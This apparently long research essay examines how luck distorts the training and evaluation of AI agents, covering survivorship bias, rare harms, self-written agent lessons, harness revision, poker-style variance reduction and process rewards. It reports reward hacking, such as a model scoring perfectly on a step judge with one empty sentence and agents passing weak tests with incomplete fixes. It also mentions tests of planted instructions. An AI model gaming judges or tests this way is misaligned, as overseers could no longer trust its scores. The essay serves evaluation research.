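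Discarding failures also removes examples of recovery. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, lists failed installations, version conflicts and dead-end repairs among the experiences that teach an agent to diagnose problems, and warns that keeping only successful runs can filter these out. *AREX-2* keeps the failed attempts inside successful runs to show the model how to continue after a setback. But a run that never recovers is still discarded, even if every decision in it was sound and it failed only because the server was down.

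### Good options that fail early

A learner can wrongly give up on a good option even if no one filters its data. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner that repeats what worked will keep trying an option it overrates and discover its mistake, but it will stop trying an option it underrates, so it won't discover that mistake.

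Suppose many firms try the careful route once and switch permanently to the shortcut if that run ends late. One firm in ten will switch, and those firms will never learn that the careful route meets the deadline in 90 percent of runs. Firms that overrate the shortcut do discover their mistake, because they keep using it. After 50 runs, 64 percent of them will have destroyed data.

Denrell and March found that the effect creates a bias against risky and new options. Here, though, it favors the riskier shortcut early on, because the careful route often fails mildly and the shortcut's severe failures are rare. Only one firm in fifty would lose data on its first shortcut run.

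The bias can arise even if a learner only samples an option less after bad results, without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's results average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner sees two results, then collects ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the expected final average is 2/12 = 0.17, because the ten new results dilute the early luck. If they average −1, it is −2/3 = −0.67. Across many learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.14, and 59 percent of learners end up below the true value of 0. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias grows to about −0.7.

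Denrell shows that better reasoning removes only part of this bias. Learners who start from accurate expectations and update by Bayes' rule have beliefs that are right on average, but in the cases he analyzes most of them still underrate the option, while a few overrate it by more. The bias fades if everyone keeps sampling. According to Denrell and March, learners who adapt slowly, imprecisely or forgetfully are more willing to try a risky or new option, but they also stay longer with bad ones.

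Reinforcement learning has a related problem with good actions that the agent hardly ever tries. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest 80 percent of the time. In 5 percent of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. If the key fails once, it is probably bad luck. After two failures, the probability that the lock has changed is 57 percent, so the hammer is the better choice.

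The researchers varied how often this switch appeared in the models' original training data, then used group-relative training without dividing by the spread. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 relevant decisions, the models learned it in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, they learned it in none of 90 runs. Training made the switch rarer, cutting its remaining probability by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

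The expected number of groups containing at least one winning hammer attempt predicted whether a training run would succeed. Runs had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. A second hammer win in the same group adds little, so larger groups did worse with the same total of 102,400 attempts. Nine of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Near the threshold, success was largely luck. Results were usually all or nothing, with 138 of 210 runs learning the switch for none of the nine rules tested and 53 learning it for all nine.

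The threshold depends on the method. Training with a lower learning rate needed two to three times as many winning groups, and dividing by the spread needed about one and a half times as many. The largest model had 85 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the figure of 35 should not be expected to hold for a commercial agent. The general point carries over more easily. In the cleanup, suppose an agent takes the careful route so rarely that a group contains one careful run and seven shortcuts. If all eight finish, they all score 1 and the agent learns nothing from the group. At least one of the seven shortcuts will destroy data in only 13 percent of such groups, so the agent has few chances to learn that the careful route is better.

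### Harms that never turn up

Even a developer who keeps every run and tries every option can miss a rare harm. If a shortcut causes a loss in 2 percent of runs, eight shortcut runs will include no loss 85 percent of the time (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). An evaluator needs 149 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one loss. The number of runs needed grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer.

| Chance of harm per run | Chance that 8 runs show none | Chance that 100 runs show none | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
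|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 85% | 13% | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.2% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | about 30,000 |

Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if n runs show no harm, the true risk is probably below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 100 clean shortcut runs, an evaluator can say only that the risk is probably below 3 percent, which is consistent with the actual 2 percent. The shortcut is worth taking only if it loses data less than about once in a thousand runs, and showing that would take about 3,000 runs without a loss.

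These figures assume that the records include the losses that happened, but driving data mostly leave them out. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) concerns models that generate video of what will happen next on the road, so that a self-driving car can compare possible maneuvers. These models are usually trained on data from careful drivers, who resolve most dangerous situations before anyone crashes. As a result, they learn what follows a dangerous moment mostly from cases that ended well.

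Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, 100 scenes from real accidents, starting half a second before the crash. The models generated a collision in 9 and 12 percent of the scenes. In the other videos, the car often slowed down, contrary to its planned path, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished. A new model that the researchers trained on accident videos as well as routine driving generated a collision in 86 percent of the scenes.

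The new model had some advantage, because the test scenes came from the same collection as its accident videos, though from different recordings. The researchers had also changed its training to put more weight on other road users, so the accident videos may not explain the whole gain. On 50 clips from the collection in which nobody crashed, the new model wrongly generated a collision in 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for each of the other models, so it wasn't simply predicting a crash whenever it saw footage of that type.

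The difference also affected braking decisions. In six trials with a research van, a pedestrian dummy on a cart crossed the road, and each model's predictions were used to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had started to cross, Vista's predictions led to braking in 30 percent of decisions, and the new model's predictions led to braking in all of them. Before the dummy moved, the new model's predictions led to unnecessary braking in 3 of 30 decisions, and Vista's in none. Six trials is a small sample, but stopping too early does much less harm than hitting a pedestrian.

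### Which errors more runs correct

| What the learner doesn't see | What more runs of the same kind do | What corrects the error |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that developers discard | Strengthen the error each round | A score or filter that counts the harm |
| Later results of an option it gave up after bad luck | Nothing, while nobody tries the option | Trying the option again on purpose |
| Wins of a good action it rarely tries | Correct the error if there are enough of them | More attempts, or showing the action in the training data |
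| Rare harms | Correct the error if the records keep the losses | Many more runs, or deliberately collected accidents |

The puzzle experiments directly support the third row. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned with the original amount. For a switch ten times rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that a run would need about 40 times the original amount of training to have an even chance of learning it.

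When a learner underestimates a rare harm, correcting the error can hurt someone else. Suppose 1,000 firms each try the shortcut eight times and keep the results to themselves. About 850 will see no loss and may reasonably think the shortcut safe, while the other 150 will have destroyed their customers' data. If the firms pooled their 8,000 runs, they would find about 160 losses and could estimate the risk quite accurately. A developer or insurer who sees all the records is best placed to do this. Public incident reports are a poor substitute because they have the opposite bias, recording losses but not the runs in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

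Rare harms matter most to people who can't spread them over many runs. A better estimate of the risk doesn't help a customer who has lost the only copy of a record. Developers can avoid some of these losses by letting agents destroy copies of the data in a sandbox, where 149 runs harm nobody. But the copies must include the kind of file that the shortcut deletes by mistake, and a developer who has never seen such a loss may not know to include one.

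## Lessons AI agents write for themselves after lucky and unlucky runs

An agent can also learn from a single run without retraining. After the run, a language model writes a lesson, which the agent reads before a later run. Policy gradient training averages scores over many runs, but the lesson is not averaged this way. Suppose a careful cleanup ends late, and the model writes that the agent should use a broad delete command when time is short. The agent may then take that shortcut in later runs because of one unlucky result.

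### How one run becomes a rule

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described an early method of this kind. A model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a model writes a reflection on what went wrong. The agent keeps its last one to three reflections and tries the same task again. It completed 130 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld this way. A misleading reflection does limited harm because it affects only further attempts at the same task and newer reflections soon replace it.

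In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had agents reuse lessons from one task on others. After each run, a model labels the run a success or a failure. The label determines which of two instructions a model receives for writing lessons from the run, and the agent adds those lessons to a permanent store. Before a new task, the agent retrieves the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks. Ouyang and colleagues report that this raised success rates on WebArena, a test of web browsing, by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points across three models.

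Unlike methods that keep only successful runs, this one also learns from failures. But its instruction for failures is to work out why the run failed and how to prevent that next time, with no mention that the agent may have chosen well and been unlucky.

### A chance failure of the better tool

Nakayashiki tested whether such lessons let chance outcomes affect later decisions. The 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each offered two tools that cost the same but differed in reliability. In a typical task, one tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the first tool's success rate from 84.2 to 83.8 percent, and one more success would raise the second's from 60.4 to 60.6 percent. An agent with this log should therefore use the first tool again, whatever happened last time. Nakayashiki designed every task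 so that the better tool stayed clearly ahead.

For each task, Nakayashiki scripted four previous runs, in which the agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from each run, using ReasoningBank's released instructions with two small changes. A fresh session of the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one note, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The table shows how often the 11 models, on average, named the worse tool.

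| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Within each row, every session had the same log and the same previous result, so only the notes differed. Sessions with an irrelevant note also included the better tool's recent failure, but the model switched tools in almost none of them. Nakayashiki's main measure subtracts what happens without the lesson, which gives (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from 9.7 to 12.6. The lesson had little effect unless the better tool had just failed. After that tool succeeded, models that read the failure lesson named the worse tool only 0.2 percent of the time.

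In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. The next session applied this lesson to its first choice in a new run and picked the worse tool. Grok 4.7 made a broader mistake when it wrote, "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." Claude Opus 5.5 called a similar failure "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool. Nakayashiki didn't measure how common each kind of lesson was.

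In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the others. Without that statement, a model might reasonably suspect that the failed tool was still broken. With the typical figures above, switching would be right if the chance that the first tool was still down were more than about 28 percent, because 0.72 × 84.2 percent is about the second tool's 60.4 percent. Much of the average effect may therefore not be a clear error, though the 4.2 points are. In both halves, the lesson contained no observations that the model didn't already have, but the models weren't told this and may have thought the lesson came from wider experience.

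### Differences between models and the two rewritten instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two other ways of instructing the writer. The first added three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions, telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, not to treat a single outcome as evidence that the decision was right or wrong, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second used one instruction for both successes and failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model named the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

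| Model | Irrelevant note | ReasoningBank's instructions | With the added note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
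| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro account for more than half of the 11.6 percent average. On the main measure, the effect was 0.35 for Qwen and zero for the three models in the first row. These comparisons between models are exploratory, but the range is wide enough that a developer can't assume a way of writing lessons that is safe with one model is safe with another.

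Tests for planted instructions may also miss the problem. When the note was only an order to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed it four times, but their own lessons misled both models.

The added note reduced the harm for three of the six most affected models by Nakayashiki's preregistered criterion, and the single instruction reduced it for five. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction looks better, but the study didn't test the two against each other, and it is unclear whether the shared wording or the permission to change nothing made the difference. The writer also saw the outcome in every version, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding it would work better, as it may for model judges.

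No failure in the experiment meant that a tool had become less reliable, so the rewritten instructions couldn't do harm by discouraging change. In real use, an agent that writes "no change needed" after a tool breaks will keep using it.

The study has other important limits. Its tasks were synthetic, and each session read one lesson once and named a tool without running it. Real agents retrieve lessons from a growing store, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. Since each model read its own lessons, the study can't separate the effects of bad writing from those of bad reading. It also didn't test a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect could come from mentioning the failure twice.

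Nakayashiki, the only author, used language models for most of the work. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with design, analysis and drafting, and GPT-6.1 Sol criticized the results. Both are among the models that showed no effect. A fixed rule scored the answers and the records are public, but no outside human has reviewed the study and nobody has replicated it.

### Why the lucky bad choice didn't spread

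Otto warned most about dumb luck, in which a bad decision turns out well, but the models in this experiment hardly ever adopted a bad decision after a lucky outcome. The harm came from bad beats, when models sometimes abandoned a good decision because it had turned out badly. The pattern resembles the hot stove effect, except that these models already had evidence that should have kept them using the better tool.

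Developers who check an agent's memory only for risky shortcuts that happened to work would miss lessons that discourage a sound method after one failure. In the cleanup, a careful run ends late 10 percent of the time. If the agent then switched to the shortcut 11.6 percent of the time, it would do so after about 1.2 percent of careful runs, losing an average of about 0.02 points per run. At Qwen's rate of 39.1 percent, the average loss would be about 0.08 points. These losses are small compared with the 1.92-point difference between the two routes, but they would recur for as long as the lesson stayed in memory.

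Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's failure instruction may explain the asymmetry, because it is worded as if something about the run was at fault. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found, similarly, that agents revising their own safeguards sometimes wrote fixes for failures that had never happened. When the agents made a single proposal, they did this only if three conditions coincided, including an instruction that presupposed failures. But the asymmetry could have other causes. The scripted agent gave a reason when it chose the better tool and none when it chose the worse one. The log also made the worse tool look bad, so one lucky success could hardly outweigh it.

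The log would not give the same protection against the cleanup's shortcut, which finishes in 98 percent of runs. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports an experiment with a similar gamble. Participants chose 100 times between an option that always paid 0 and one that paid 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lost 10, for an average of −0.1. They didn't know the odds, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. People took the gamble 71 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash took it 74 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model and on how it received its past results.

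After a loss, the models mostly avoided the gamble on the next choice, but by the choice after that the reaction had almost disappeared. Across four such tasks, 78 to 91 percent of the models' choices matched a rule of picking whichever option had just paid more, compared with 67 percent of people's choices. Following that rule means taking the losing gamble nine times out of ten. Both models date from 2024, and the newer models in Nakayashiki's study rarely overreacted to a failure when they had the log and an irrelevant note.

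Older models also seem to have preferred options that win often. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave four models, including GPT-4, repeated choices between slot machines. In one task, the models tended to prefer machines that beat their rivals most of the time, even if they paid less on average. Adding written comparisons of the results to the prompt raised the models' accuracy from 75 to 82 percent on the pairs they had practised, but lowered it from 77 to 73 percent on new combinations. A stored lesson can have the same weakness if it records which option won but not by how much.

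### Changes adopted after a few good runs

In a more realistic test, a lucky success did enter an agent's memory. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested ReasoningBank and an earlier method, Agent Workflow Memory, which saves procedures from successful runs. On some map tasks the website didn't load properly, so the agent estimated the distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass. The agent then saved the trick as a lesson and used it in later tasks, and it did so more often when it had saved the trick earlier. Unlike the models in Nakayashiki's experiment, this agent had no log of how often the trick failed.

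With GPT-5-mini as the model, ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, in which they tend to get harder. That gain could be chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, success fell 4.5 points below that of an agent with no memory. Identical runs also varied more with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, though each comparison rested on only three runs. Luck early in a run can affect everything after it, since the agent builds on what it has written. Giving the model that writes the lessons the grading criteria, the website's error messages and clearer limits on what the agent could do recovered 31 percent of the loss from shuffling.

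Some agents also rewrite their harness, which is the prompts, tools and control rules around the model. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent revise the harness of another that operated a simulated robot arm. After each revision, they ran the same set of training cases and kept the change only if the revised harness succeeded on more of them than the current version. They repeated this for 30 rounds with sets of different sizes, then tested the final version on 100 runs of new tasks. The original harness had succeeded 51 percent of the time on those tasks.

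| Training runs per round | Training success, first and final version | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% → 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% → 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 40% → 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 41% → 60% | 67% |

With five runs, one changed result moves the success rate by 20 points, so a revision can score higher by luck. The version that doubled its training score this way did no better than the original on new tasks. Wei and colleagues ran each campaign only once. Differences of a few points on 100 runs could be due to chance, but the 16-point gain in the last row is harder to attribute to it. When they accepted every revision without a comparison, performance fell at all four sizes, and with five runs per round it fell from 40 percent to zero within 20 rounds.

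A lucky win can also block later improvements, because the winner's inflated score becomes the one to beat. The procedure in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) avoids this by testing each accepted version again before the next round. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets the stricter aim that an agent should adopt a change only with sufficient evidence that it improves the average result on the tasks users will bring. A better score on the test cases alone doesn't establish that improvement.

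In the cleanup example, a second test can help a lot. Suppose a revision makes the agent take the shortcut, and the developers score lost data at −100. Over 100 runs, the shortcut scores higher than the careful route only if it destroys nothing, which happens 13 percent of the time. If the developers do another 100 runs and reverse the change after any loss, the shortcut passes both tests less than 2 percent of the time.

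## Ways to score the decision instead of the result

Testing a revised harness a second time keeps out most changes that only did well by luck, because the same luck rarely comes up twice. An evaluator can also run an agent so many times that luck hardly affects its average score. Other methods need fewer runs but more knowledge, such as subtracting the luck from each score, checking the agent's steps, or estimating the risk the agent took before the outcome is known.

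### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose one agent finishes 98 percent of its tasks and another finishes 90 percent. If an evaluator runs each of them ten times, the weaker agent ties or wins 42 percent of the time. A common rule for choosing the number of runs accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a difference between equal agents and a 20 percent chance of missing a real one:

runs of each agent = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

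Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the two accepted error rates. For success rates of 90 and 98 percent, the rule gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0196) / 0.0064, or about 135 runs of each agent, and smaller gaps require far more.

| True success rates | Runs of each agent |
|---|---|
| 90% and 98% | about 135 |
| 50% and 58% | about 605 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 |
| 90% and 92% | about 3,200 |

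In the cleanup example, the shortcut finishes 98 percent of the time and the careful route 90 percent. If the score records only whether the job finished, 135 runs of each will usually convince the evaluator that the shortcut is better. If destroyed data scores −100, the careful route leads by 1.92 points on average, but the rare losses make the shortcut's scores vary so much that the evaluator needs about 430 runs of each under the same rule. Showing that the shortcut is worse overall therefore takes about three times as many runs as showing that it finishes more often.

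Choosing the top scorer among many agents can also reward luck. Suppose 20 agents all have a true success rate of 90 percent, and an evaluator runs each one 100 times. The top scorer will reach about 95 percent on average, but because its lead came from luck, it will probably fall back to about 90 percent if the evaluator runs it another 100 times.

When agents do differ, the winner is usually both better and luckier than average. Suppose the agents' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points around 90 percent. Over 100 runs, luck adds a standard deviation of about 3 points, so skill accounts for 2² / (2² + 3²), or 31 percent, of the variance in measured scores. If an agent scores 96 percent, the best estimate of its true rate keeps 31 percent of its 6-point lead over the average, which gives about 92 percent. ECPO applies the same kind of shrinkage to rarely tried actions. An evaluator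 can avoid the calculation by choosing the winner on one set of runs and reporting its score on a fresh set.

Repeated runs require a repeatable task and tolerable failures. They also can't show whether an agent decided well on one particular occasion, which is what a customer who lost his records wants to know.

### Subtracting the luck from a poker score

Poker researchers face an extreme form of the same problem. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes). Professionals consider that margin huge, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) point out in *AIVAT* that the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

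Their method, also called AIVAT, corrects each hand for its luck. It works roughly as follows.

1. The evaluator chooses a rule that estimates how much any situation in the game is worth to the player.
2. At each chance event, such as the dealing of a card, the evaluator averages the estimated value over everything that could have happened, weighting each possibility by its known probability.
3. The evaluator subtracts the estimated value of what did happen from this average. A good card therefore gives a negative correction and a bad card a positive one.
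4. The evaluator adds all the corrections to the chips the player won or lost.

The corrections average to zero over many hands, so the adjusted score is right on average even if the value estimates are poor. Better estimates remove more noise.

The same calculation works for the cleanup. Before the chance event, the shortcut's expected score is −1.02. A lucky run scores 1 and gets a correction of −1.02 − 1 = −2.02. An unlucky run scores −100 and gets a correction of −1.02 + 100 = 98.98. Both runs end with an adjusted score of −1.02.

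| Evaluator's estimate | Lucky run, adjusted | Unlucky run, adjusted | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 2%, loss worth −100 (both right) | −1.02 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| Risk of 2%, loss worth −50 | −0.02 | −50.02 | −1.02 |
| Risk of 0.1%, loss worth −100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An evaluator who misjudges the value of a loss gets noisier scores that are still right on average, but one who misjudges the probability gives every run the same wrong score. The shortcut then looks as good as the careful route, and because the scores don't vary, the evaluator would be completely confident in the mistake.

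AIVAT also averages over all the private cards a player might have held, because the opponents couldn't see them and would have acted the same way. If the evaluator knows the player's strategy, AIVAT treats the player's random choices as chance events too. In a million simulated hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the scores from 26.0 chips to 8.1, so an evaluator would need only about a tenth as many hands. An earlier method that corrects only for the cards cut it to 21.3, so an evaluator would need about two-thirds as many.

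The correction for the player's own choices makes sense for comparing players but not for judging decisions. Suppose an agent takes the careful route in 70 percent of its runs and the shortcut in 30 percent. AIVAT with perfect estimates would give every run a score of 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × (−1.02) = 0.32, whichever route the agent took. To judge a particular choice, an evaluator should subtract only the luck that came after it, which gives up much of the reduction in variance.

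Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, describe an experiment in which the poker program Pluribus lost chips overall against five humans at a time, although AIVAT showed that it was playing at a superhuman level. They also show how an evaluator could abuse the method. Using 10,000 hands from that experiment, they tuned the value rule after the hands had been played, and all 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to have won more than 2 big blinds per hand. Poker players consider a twentieth of that immense, and the players can't all have won, because one player's gain is another's loss. Depending on the tuning, the same player appeared to have won significantly or lost significantly. Kim and Sandholm conclude that evaluators must fix the value rule before they see the results. They add that the published results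 for Pluribus were correct.

An evaluator of AI agents would therefore need to know the probabilities of the chance events, record each event, and fix the value estimates in advance. This is feasible in a simulator like Sakib's back office, where the designer sets the fault rates and could also give paired runs the same chance events. In a customer's data store, nobody knows how likely a delete command is to remove a needed file, and a bad guess produces the result in the last row of the table.

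Value estimates are also hard to obtain. Some methods estimate a situation's value by restarting from it many times and counting the successes. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rules these methods out for robots, because nobody can reset the physical world at will. Nor can an agent that has already emailed a customer go back to the moment before it sent the email.

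### Checking how the agent worked

An evaluator who has the agent's log can read its decisions there instead of inferring them from scores. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, built a program that grades how a coding agent works. They collected 2,614 runs of the agent OpenHands, using eight models, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For 47 of these tasks, at least five runs had passed, which was enough to build a reference. Those 47 tasks account for 1,815 of the runs, of which 1,136 passed.

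The program labels each action as exploring, implementing, verifying or organizing. It merges passing runs of the same task into a map of known solutions, leaving out the run it is about to grade. It then scores that run from 0 to 100, mainly on how much of the map it covers and how orderly its work was. Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "Ideal" if it scores at least 70, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and "Lucky" below 47. Of the passing runs, 20.2 percent were Ideal, 69.1 percent were Solid and 10.7 percent (122 runs) were Lucky.

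| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by process score | "Lucky" share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
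| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

Ranking by process score changed every model's place and moved GPT-4o up five, to third. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make it the third-best model, because its process score covers only the one-third of its runs that passed. They report that the ranking by process score stays the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved.

"Lucky" here means that the process was weak under the program's own scoring rule. It doesn't mean that the agent succeeded by chance, because nobody reran these agents to see how often the same way of working would pass. The categories that Sahoo and colleagues assigned to the 122 runs show the difference.

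- In 42 runs, the agent kept trying similar edits until the tests passed. This wastes effort, but an agent that can run the tests as often as it likes may nearly always succeed this way.
- In 41 runs, the agent made an incomplete fix that the tests were too weak to catch. The same fix would pass every time, so the fault lies in the score.
- In 19 runs, the agent made a quick change without checking it. These are the closest to the cleanup's shortcut.
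- In 5 runs, the agent explored far more than it needed to.
- In 15 runs, the agent found a valid solution that differed from the ones in the map.

The 10.7 percent figure would also have been different with a cutoff a few points higher or lower. Sahoo and colleagues took the cutoff from a pilot study of 278 other runs, where it best separated passes from failures under a slightly different formula.

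Because the map comes only from passing runs, it has the same weakness as training data without failures. The program doesn't count any step in the map as waste. If most successful cleanups had used a broad delete command, that command would be in the map, and a careful agent might lose points for working differently.

Any check of the steps also depends on the log. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) points out that a log records what an agent did but not why, which evidence it trusted, or why it thought it knew enough to stop. A log can show that the cleanup agent never listed the folder before deleting it, which is enough to find the agent negligent under the foreseeable-harm standard, but the log may not show whether the agent understood the danger.

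### Rewarding good steps in training

Developers can also build the check into training. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes process supervision, which gives a reward for each step, from outcome supervision, which reveals only the total reward for a complete attempt. Process supervision can therefore correct an agent that makes a mistake halfway but still reaches the right answer.

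The comparison goes back to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), whose *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* used grade-school math problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5 percent of them wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3 percent wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among the correct answers, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8 percent of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4 percent of the imitation-trained model's. These rates fell to 12.4 and 4.4 percent when a reward model picked the best of 96 attempts. The estimates are rough because raters read only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8 percent would be 7.9 if both raters had to agree that a step was wrong and 31.7 if one was enough.

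Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for scoring steps on harder problems. Human labelers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or unclear. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, and had each choose among many solutions to the same problem. The step-trained model chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems in a difficult mathematics test, well ahead of the outcome-trained model. On 234 newer exam problems, the step-trained model scored 72.9 percent and the outcome-trained model 63.8 percent. The two models had learned from different data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions for both. The researchers used the reward models only to choose solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

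A step in a proof is right or wrong whatever happens next. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single action by an agent is less clear-cut, and that developers must estimate it from eventual outcomes. Those estimates still depend on luck. If developers grade the broad delete command by continuing the run eight times, there is an 85 percent chance that they will see no loss and give the step full marks. The paper instead proposes a program that checks each step against declared rules, with no learned judge. In the cleanup, such a program could reject any delete command that doesn't list its files, but it can enforce only the rules that somebody thought to write.

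Recent experiments don't all favor process rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used group-relative training on a very small model (0.5 billion parameters). The process reward was the share of steps that matched the reference solution's intermediate results.

| Reward in training | Correct answers, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% |
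| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

Process rewards produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract claims the opposite about the reasoning. Models trained this way wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves, presumably because each matching step earned credit. With only 45 problems, 22 and 40 percent are 10 and 18 solutions. Adding a little outcome reward to process training seems to have helped a lot, while adding a little process reward to outcome training may have made it worse.

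In a test closer to agent work, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that data-analysis agents trained with process rewards beat those trained on outcomes alone. After about 200 steps of outcome-only training, the agents' attempts had become much less varied and their scores had stopped rising.

A model can also learn to get high scores from a learned judge of steps without solving the problems. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on problems from a hard mathematics competition, using only a step judge's scores as the reward. With one judge, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the model never got more than 4 percent of the answers right. With another, the model reached a perfect score within 100 training steps by writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and it got every answer wrong. The sentence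 scored perfectly because that judge checked only for mistakes, and it contained none.

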